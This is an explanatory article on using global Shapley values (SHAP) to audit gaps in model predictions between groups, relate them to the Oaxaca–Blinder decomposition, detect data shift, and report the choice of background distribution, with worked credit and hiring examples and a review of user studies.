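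For most tree models, there is now little reason to subsample the background to save time. These algorithms don't return separate values for each baseline, but the lender can still calculate an interval by running them again with the foreground and background swapped.

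## What do global Shapley values show about differences between groups?

An auditor who wants to know why a lender's model scores women lower than men can use the women as the foreground and the men as the background. By the sum rule, the features' signed global values then add up to the women's mean score minus the men's.

If the model outputs 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a group's mean output is the share of its members whom the model accepts. Demographic parity means that this share is the same in both groups, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between the two shares. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) note in *Shapley meets Rawls* that demographic parity can require equal acceptance rates for groups with different qualifications, which some people consider unfair.

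The values add up to the gap in acceptance rates only if the auditor explains the lender's decisions rather than the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model gives every woman a 0.49 probability of repaying and every man 0.51, and the lender accepts anyone above 0.5. The values for the probabilities add up to −0.02, but the values for the decisions add up to −1. Begley and colleagues explain probabilities, so their total is the gap that would arise if the lender accepted each applicant at random, with a chance equal to the applicant's predicted probability of repaying.

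### How much of the gap runs through the trait itself?

Suppose a credit model gives 4 points for being a man, 2 points for each year in the current job and 1 point for each $10,000 of income. The men average 6 years and $50,000, and the women average 3 years and $40,000.

| Feature | Women's mean contribution | Men's mean contribution | Global value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Years in job | 6 | 12 | −6 |
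| Income | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | 21 | −11 |

The split is meant to show that 4 of the 11 points come from sex itself and 7 from other features. Laberge and colleagues explain that an auditor might want this split because a company may admit that its model favors men but argue that the difference has acceptable grounds. For example, if a job requires physical strength, a model that selects for strength will accept more men, and the auditor needs to know whether the model uses strength or sex.

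Laberge and colleagues illustrate the split with two models that classify the same data perfectly. The protected trait has a global value of −1 in the first model and 0 in the second. Since the outputs lie between 0 and 1, a value of −1 is possible only if the first model rejects everyone in one group and accepts everyone in the other. The second model is also perfectly accurate, so it makes the same decisions and has the same gap of −1, but its gap comes from another feature correlated with the trait. They call the second model indirectly unfair.

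The trait's global Shapley value describes the model's formula, and a value of zero doesn't show that the groups fare equally well. *Null importance* (2026) treats demographic parity as a requirement that predictions be statistically unrelated to the trait. A model can ignore the trait column and still fail this requirement.

Begley and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the network further, penalizing any change in its output when only the entry for sex changed. The global value of sex fell to zero, but the gap between men and women shrank only from 0.193 to 0.184. The two versions made the same prediction in more than 98% of the test cases. The values of marital status and relationship (a column whose categories include "husband" and "wife") rose to make up most of the difference.

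*FairLint-DL* (2026) found a similar mismatch for race in the same census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between the racial groups' rates of favorable predictions was 0.564, where 1 would mean parity. The paper suggests that race acts through correlated features. This is plausible, but the usual importance score can also be small when a model uses a trait directly, if few people have that trait. If a linear model adds $\beta$ points for a trait that a share $p$ of the population has, the trait's Shapley value is $\beta$ in a comparison between people with and without it, but its mean absolute value over the whole population is only $2p(1-p)|\beta|$. For a 10% minority, that is $0.18|\beta|$.

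A trait's Shapley value can also be zero when the model uses the trait directly, because its effects can cancel. For example, a model might give women an extra point for having a steady job and take a point away for not having one. If half of each sex has a steady job, the Shapley value of sex is zero.

The other features' shares can include effects of past discrimination. If women have spent less time in their current jobs because employers treated them worse in the past, the 6 points for years in the job include the effect of that treatment. Shapley values can't separate that effect from differences that have nothing to do with discrimination.

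### Gaps that cancel

Lundberg tested this kind of split on 10,000 simulated loan applicants in SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*. In the simulation, men and women are equally likely to default, so any gap in predicted risk comes from errors in the data or the model. Each row of the table describes a different version of the data.

| Errors and features in the data | Gap in predicted risk | Features with the main shares |
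|---|---|---|
| No errors | None | None |
| Women's income is under-reported | Women higher | Reported income |
| Women's defaults are under-reported | None | None |
| The same, with a purchase score correlated with sex | Women lower | Purchase score |
| The same, and women's job history is under-reported too | None measurable | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |
| The same, with sex as a feature | Larger than in the row above | Sex and job history |

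In the third row, the recorded default rate is 30% for women and 40% for men, but the model can't reproduce the difference because none of its features indicates who is a woman. The purchase score lets the model reproduce it. In the fifth row, two errors cancel in the total, but both are visible in the features' shares. Women with a low purchase score are still worse off than they should be, because the error in job history counts against them and the other error does little to offset it.

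Adding sex as a feature moves the purchase score's whole share of the gap to sex and doesn't change job history's share. Lundberg uses this difference to distinguish errors in the recorded defaults from errors in a feature. Sex's share also depends on which columns the model can use. The recorded defaults have the same bias in the last two rows, but sex gets none of the gap in one and a large share in the other.

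The second row has a different limitation. Reported income would get the same kind of share whether women's income was under-reported or they really did earn less, so an auditor would need evidence from outside the model to know whether to correct the income data.

Real models can have offsetting shares too. Begley and colleagues trained a correction to reduce the gap in their census model. The corrected model came close to demographic parity by treating the sexes differently, so that the effects of sex and relationship almost exactly offset those of marital status and the other features.

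*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) therefore proposes a stricter test, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* also describes. A second model is trained to predict each person's protected trait from the Shapley values of the first model's prediction for that person. If the second model does better than chance, the first model fails the test. The test detects offsetting shares, but it can't show which differences are acceptable. A model that selects only for physical strength would also fail, because strength helps to predict sex.

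### Swapping the groups and changing the background

It might seem to matter whether the women or the men are the foreground. But exchanging an explained input and its baseline reverses the sign of every local value, so averaging over all pairs of a woman and a man gives

$$\Phi_i(f,M,W) = -\Phi_i(f,W,M),$$

where $W$ stands for the women and $M$ for the men. Swapping the groups changes the question from why women score lower to why men score higher, and every feature keeps the same size and rank.

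Using the whole population as the background also leaves the ranking unchanged. Let $p$ be the women's share of the population, so that the background is the mixture $P = pW + (1-p)M$. Global values are linear in the background, which gives

$$\Phi_i(f,W,P) = p\,\Phi_i(f,W,W) + (1-p)\,\Phi_i(f,W,M) = (1-p)\,\Phi_i(f,W,M).$$

The first term is zero because a group compared with itself has signed values of zero. So the women's values against everyone are their values against the men, multiplied by the men's share of the population. By the same argument, the men's values against everyone are $-p\,\Phi_i(f,W,M)$.

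Subtracting the men's values from the women's gives $\Phi_i(f,W,M)$ again. The methods in this section therefore give identical results with full data and marginal fill-in. Begley and colleagues and SHAP's article compute local values against a background from the whole population and subtract one group's average from the other's, while Laberge and colleagues compare the groups directly.

The next table applies this to the credit model, with women making up 40% of the population. The last row uses a background of men who have spent as long in their jobs as the women, and we assume that these men earn $45,000 on average.

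| Comparison | Sex | Years in job | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | −4 | −6 | −1 | −11 |
| Men against women | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Women against everyone | −2.4 | −3.6 | −0.6 | −6.6 |
| Men against everyone | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Women against men with equal years in job | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | −4.5 |

Years in the job rank first in the first four rows, but sex ranks first in the last row because matching leaves no difference in years to explain.

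An audit comparing two groups can therefore follow Pliatsika's suggestion and use the whole population as the background to rank features, although the values will add up to less than the gap between the groups. This doesn't extend to three or more groups, because the women's values against the whole population would then mix comparisons with several other groups, and the ranking could differ from the ranking in any one of those comparisons. It also doesn't apply to the usual bar chart, which drops the signs of the values, so the results are no longer linear in the background distribution.

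Amri-Jouidel and colleagues distinguish a feature that raises both groups' acceptance rates, but the men's by more, from one that raises the men's rate and lowers the women's. This matters for choosing a remedy, since reducing the first feature's influence would close the gap by lowering both rates, while reducing the second's would raise the women's rate. An auditor can't use Shapley values computed against the whole population to tell these cases apart, because a feature's value for one group always has the opposite sign to its value for the other, unless both are zero. The auditor would need a reference point outside the two groups, or could change the model and measure the effect on each rate.

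Begley and colleagues also cover matched comparisons, which they call conditional demographic parity. The analyst chooses "resolving variables", characteristics that may fairly lead to different outcomes, and compares the groups only among people who match on them. The Shapley values then add up to the gap between the groups within each matched set. Choosing these variables is a moral and legal judgment, because matching hides any disadvantage that affects outcomes through them.

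### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists have split gaps between groups in a similar way since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separate papers on wage differences. According to *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017), the method named after them divides a gap into a part that comes from differences in the groups' characteristics and an unexplained remainder.

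The analyst fits a separate linear regression to each group. For groups $H$ and $K$, with mean characteristics $\mu$, slopes $\beta$ and intercepts $\alpha$, the gap in mean outcomes is

$$\underbrace{(\mu_H-\mu_K)^\top\beta_H}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{\mu_K^\top(\beta_H-\beta_K)+\alpha_H-\alpha_K}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

This version uses $H$ as the reference group. Using $K$ instead puts $\beta_K$ in the explained part and $\mu_H$ in the unexplained part. This can change the size of each part but not their total.

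In the credit model above, the slopes are the same for both sexes and the intercepts differ by 4 points. With either reference group, the explained part is −7, which is the combined Shapley value of years and income, and the unexplained part is −4, which is the Shapley value of sex.

If the slopes differ, we can still combine the two regressions into a single model that has group membership as an input and uses the matching intercept and slopes. Take $H$ as the foreground and $K$ as the background. In half of all orders, group membership switches before feature $j$, so the change in $j$ is multiplied by $H$'s slope. In the other half, it is multiplied by $K$'s. The feature's global value is therefore

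$$\Phi_j = (\mu_{H,j}-\mu_{K,j})\,\frac{\beta_{H,j}+\beta_{K,j}}{2},$$

and group membership gets the average of the two unexplained parts. So the Shapley values don't depend on which group comes first because they average the two Oaxaca–Blinder answers.

Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that such an average can hide a disagreement. They studied deaths among intensive-care patients. Among those with moderately raised heart rates, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the women's.

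| Slopes used for the explained part | Explained | Unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | 0.021 | 0.014 | 0.035 |
| Men's | −0.007 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Average of the two | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.035 |

The men's condition on admission seems to put them at higher risk when evaluated with the women's slopes, but at slightly lower risk with the men's slopes. The average of the two estimates suggests a small harmful effect and hides their difference in sign. Neither the negative estimate nor the total gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, so this one case is weak evidence of a real reversal.

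Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 overlapping subsets of the patients. With linear regression, the explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets, but in only 2 of these was at least one of the conflicting estimates significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tabular data, there were 76 sign changes, 19 of them significant by the same standard. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting results for both reference groups. For a model that uses the trait, an auditor can similarly switch the trait before all the other features, then after them, and report both changes alongside the Shapley value.

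Oaxaca and Blinder's method explains a gap in real outcomes, such as wages or deaths, while global Shapley values explain a gap in a model's predictions. If a lender's model underestimates how often women repay, its predictions can show a gap between men and women that doesn't exist in the actual repayments.

### Old data and new data

The same comparison works for data that have changed since a model was trained. With recent inputs as the foreground and training inputs as the background, the values divide the change in the mean prediction among the features.

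An example in *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) shows why the total isn't enough. A model adds two features. In the training data, the first ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both, so someone who monitors only the predictions won't notice the change, but the global values are 1 and −1. Mougan and colleagues also train a classifier to tell old explanations from new ones. This classifier can detect even changes that leave every average the same.

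*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) compares each new input with its most likely counterpart in the training data instead of with the whole training set. If a camera has specks on its lens, the counterpart of a new image would be a similar image without the specks. The attributions then reflect the specks more than ordinary differences between scenes. This is another matched background, and its usefulness depends on how good the matches are.

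### Who should draw the sample?

An audit often relies on samples because the company doesn't want to hand over all its records. Laberge and colleagues showed that whoever selects the background sample can make a protected trait look less important than it is. The auditor, rather than the company, should therefore select the sample at random from the complete records of both groups. If privacy rules prevent the records from leaving the company, the auditor can run the calculation on the company's computers. For most tree models, the fast algorithms described earlier can use every record, so the auditor doesn't need a sample.

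## What should a report state, and does the choice matter to its readers?

In the hiring example, the test has a longer bar than experience both against the rival firm's applicants (9 to 2) and against the hires themselves (3 to 2). A list that gives only the order of the features would be the same in both cases, so unless the employer names the background, readers can't tell whether the hires were compared with outsiders or with each other. Another analyst who tries to reproduce the list using applicants from college as the background will get the opposite order. Sarpong and Commey call this dependence a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present a result as canonical when it depends on that choice.

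Global rankings are common in medical research. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, lists 64 studies that used explanation methods, most often SHAP and usually to rank features globally. In *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 77 studies and found that many reported their feature definitions and the reasoning behind their explanations incompletely. They also counted how often each kind of predictor appeared in the top ten of each model's global ranking. Where those rankings come from SHAP, the count may combine rankings that measure different things because they used different backgrounds, and readers can't check this unless each study names its background.

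### Two proposals for disclosure

Pliatsika proposes a Shapley Card, a short form with eight entries that accompanies an explanation. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 checklist has ten items for papers that use local additive attributions. The table matches the card's entries with the checklist's numbered items.

| Subject | Shapley Card | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended context | |
| Cases | Explained unit or units | 1: the input, and whether the result is local or aggregated |
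| Model | Model and its input space | 1: architecture and training data |
| Output | Target, with its units and scale | 1: probability, raw score, loss or other output |
| Features | Attributes, including any grouping | 2: grouping, and whether displayed values keep their signs |
| Background | Reference data | 3: baseline or distribution, and number of samples |
| Fill-in | Distributional assumptions | 4: value function |
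| Coalitions | Other: implementation | 5: sampling strategy and budget |
| Guarantees | | 6: properties the method satisfies and those it doesn't |
| Approximation | Other: method and expected error | 7: error, random seeds and variance |
| Sanity checks | | 8: effect of randomizing the model or the labels |
| Quality metrics | | 9: one for faithfulness to the model, one for stability |
| Known problems | | 10: failure modes that apply in this setting |

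Both proposals cover the choices that define the Shapley values: the model, its output, the features, the background and how absent features are filled in. Pliatsika adds the purpose of the explanation, and Sarpong and Commey add evidence that the attributions reflect the model. For example, if randomizing the model's parameters hardly changes the attributions, they reveal little about what the model learned.

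Pliatsika illustrates the card with made-up data on auditions for a survival show. Men with medium muscle mass get a "maybe", but women with medium muscle mass also need a height above 50 on the dataset's scale. One woman has medium muscle mass and a height of 47, so the model returns "no". With SHAP's usual settings and the whole training set as background, muscle mass is the most important feature. Her agent wants to know why she didn't get a "maybe", so Pliatsika uses only contestants who got one as the background and explains whether the model returns "maybe". Muscle mass then contributes nothing, and gender becomes the main reason. The two cards differ in both the reference data and the target, so the example supports disclosing both but doesn't show how much of the change comes from the background alone.

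One objection is that so many choices will overwhelm readers and make models harder to compare, so a standard configuration would be better. Pliatsika replies that a standard configuration also fixes the question, and the reader may have a different one. An analyst can partly address both concerns by reporting results against both the whole population and the background that fits the question.

Neither proposal fully covers global values. The card's entry for explained units can hold a whole foreground, and the checklist includes the number of baselines, but neither has an entry for how many inputs the analyst explained or how they were chosen. The checklist covers whether displayed values keep their signs, but not whether the analyst dropped the signs before or after averaging over the background. In an earlier example, that order alone determined whether housing or income ranked first.

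Sarpong and Commey's sample entry also shows how easily a report can omit sampling error. It explains a credit model using 1,000 reference rows from the training distribution and states that there is no sampling error because the tree algorithm is exact. The values are exact for those 1,000 rows, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values. If the intended background is the whole training distribution, the report needs an interval.

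Even a complete list of settings isn't enough for a reader to know what the numbers mean. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that the provider of an explanation should state what readers can and can't conclude from it. In their medical example, the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients, so a doctor might infer that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age. For one patient, the predicted risk falls as age increases, because changing age also changes the SHAP values of other features. Their explanation card shows how much the prediction changes for similar patients when only age changes. If these changes vary widely, the doctor shouldn't use the SHAP values to judge the effect of age.

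Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them the information needed to interpret their output. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for those built into certain regulated products.

### Checking other backgrounds

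An analyst can test how much a ranking depends on the background in five steps.

1. Before computing any values, write down the question, the foreground, the summary and two or three backgrounds that could reasonably fit the question.
2. Compute the global values against each background, with the same model, foreground and fill-in.
3. Measure how closely the rankings agree, and resample the data rows many times to get an interval for the agreement.
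4. Measure the agreement between separate samples from the same background, to see how much disagreement comes from sampling alone.
5. Report which top features hold their place under every background and which ones don't.

For the third step, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses the Jaccard distance between the top few features, which ignores their order, and rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list. With $d$ features, the overlap score is

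$$(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1-\tfrac1d,$$

where $A_\ell$ is the share of the first $\ell$ features that the two rankings have in common. Identical rankings score 1. But two features in opposite orders still score 0.5, because both lists contain the same two features by the end, so the score needs a yardstick. The study uses randomly perturbed rankings for this. Comparing only the sizes of the values isn't enough, because the top features in the study's borrower data often changed between runs even though the values barely did.

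Some papers check only the sample size. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of binders made from industrial slag, compares backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows over ten splits of the data, and the global rankings hardly change. *φ-Table* varies the number of explained inputs instead, and finds that rankings from samples of 50 to 300 are close to those from samples of up to 600. These checks help detect sampling noise, but they can't show how the rankings would change with a different population.

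### A sample report

Suppose the employer has hired 400 people and wants to know why they score higher than other applicants. Of the others, 60% came from college and 40% from the rival firm. In each group, experience and test marks are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1. A short report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find what separates the hires from other applicants in the model's scores |
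| Model and output | 2 points per year of experience plus 3 per test mark; raw score |
| Features | Years of experience and test marks, ungrouped |
| Foreground | All 400 hires; mean score 22 |
| Backgrounds, chosen in advance | College applicants; rival firm's applicants; all other applicants. Mean score 11 in each |
| Fill-in | Marginal |
| Summary | Local values averaged over all pairs, signs kept |
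| Calculation | Exact for each pair; 1,000 baselines drawn at random from each background |

For simplicity, the sample estimates in the results equal the true values. The margins are for 95% intervals and include only the background's sampling error, because the report covers every hire.

| Background | Experience | Test | Experience minus test |
|---|---|---|---|
| College applicants | 8 | 3 | 5 ± 0.22 |
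| Rival firm's applicants | 2 | 9 | −7 ± 0.22 |
| All other applicants | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.2 ± 0.43 |

The report should then state that neither feature ranks first under every background. The college and rival-firm backgrounds rank the two features in opposite orders (a Kendall correlation of −1), and sampling error can't explain the reversal because both intervals are far from zero. Against all other applicants, the order is uncertain, and the interval is wider because that background mixes two very different groups. But both features have positive values against all three backgrounds, so the employer can say that experience and test marks both help to explain the hires' higher scores.

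### Do readers decide differently?

In an April 2026 audit, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested how the choice of Shapley value affects people. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. For each case, participants decided whether there was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

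The screen showed the case's data, the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, and short reasons generated from them. The researchers kept the layout the same, randomly varied the kind of Shapley value, and showed some cases without an explanation. They trained neural networks to produce all eight kinds of value in the same way, so that differences between algorithms would not affect the comparison.

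Seven of the eight variants amount to different backgrounds, and the eighth uses conditional fill-in. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for factors such as case difficulty and the participant's experience. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from cases without an explanation, and for clarity it means no difference from the average over all explanations.

| Variant | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
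|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Real data, marginal fill-in | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Columns drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Real data, conditional fill-in | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Cases with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

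None of the variants reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for real data with marginal fill-in runs from about 0.5 to 1.1, so a sizeable loss of accuracy is still possible. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that the choice has no meaningful effect on review time either, although the median review took about 16% longer with the all-zero baseline than without an explanation.

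The choice had clearer effects on how participants felt about their decisions. The mean baseline, conditional fill-in and counterfactuals raised confidence the most, without a matching gain in accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead to automation bias, where people rely too heavily on a system's output. But higher confidence doesn't by itself show that participants followed wrong scores more often.

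The audit also tested whether automatic quality metrics predict people's reactions. One common metric removes the top-ranked features and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls, and another adds them back and measures how quickly it rises. The all-zero baseline did best on the removal test, but participants found it the least clear. Restricting the background to a range of predictions did best on the addition test and concentrated the attributions on the fewest features, but participants often found it confusing too. Across all cases, none of the standard metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence among participants.

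These metrics can still be useful for checking whether an explanation matches the model, as in Sarpong and Commey's checklist, but they can't replace a test with users. Clarity isn't a sufficient goal either, because participants gave the highest clarity ratings when the columns were drawn separately, which creates even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal fill-in.

User studies that vary the background distribution are rare. Albini and colleagues argue that customers can relate more easily to similar customers than to a whole training set, but their experiments simulated applicants' responses. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), seven participants found SHAP plots easier to understand with text suited to what they already knew, but the study changed only the presentation.

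Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, tested explanations of why a software agent took one action and not another. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred these contrastive explanations and trusted the agent more. But explaining the agent's behavior had no clear benefit overall, and a full explanation was sometimes worse than none. The study did not involve Shapley values or a choice between populations.

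The audit doesn't settle whether the choice of background matters to readers of global rankings, because its participants saw explanations of single cases and always had the same task. A more direct test would show people the college and rival-firm rankings from the hiring example, name the background for only half of those people, and ask everyone why the hires score higher than each group.
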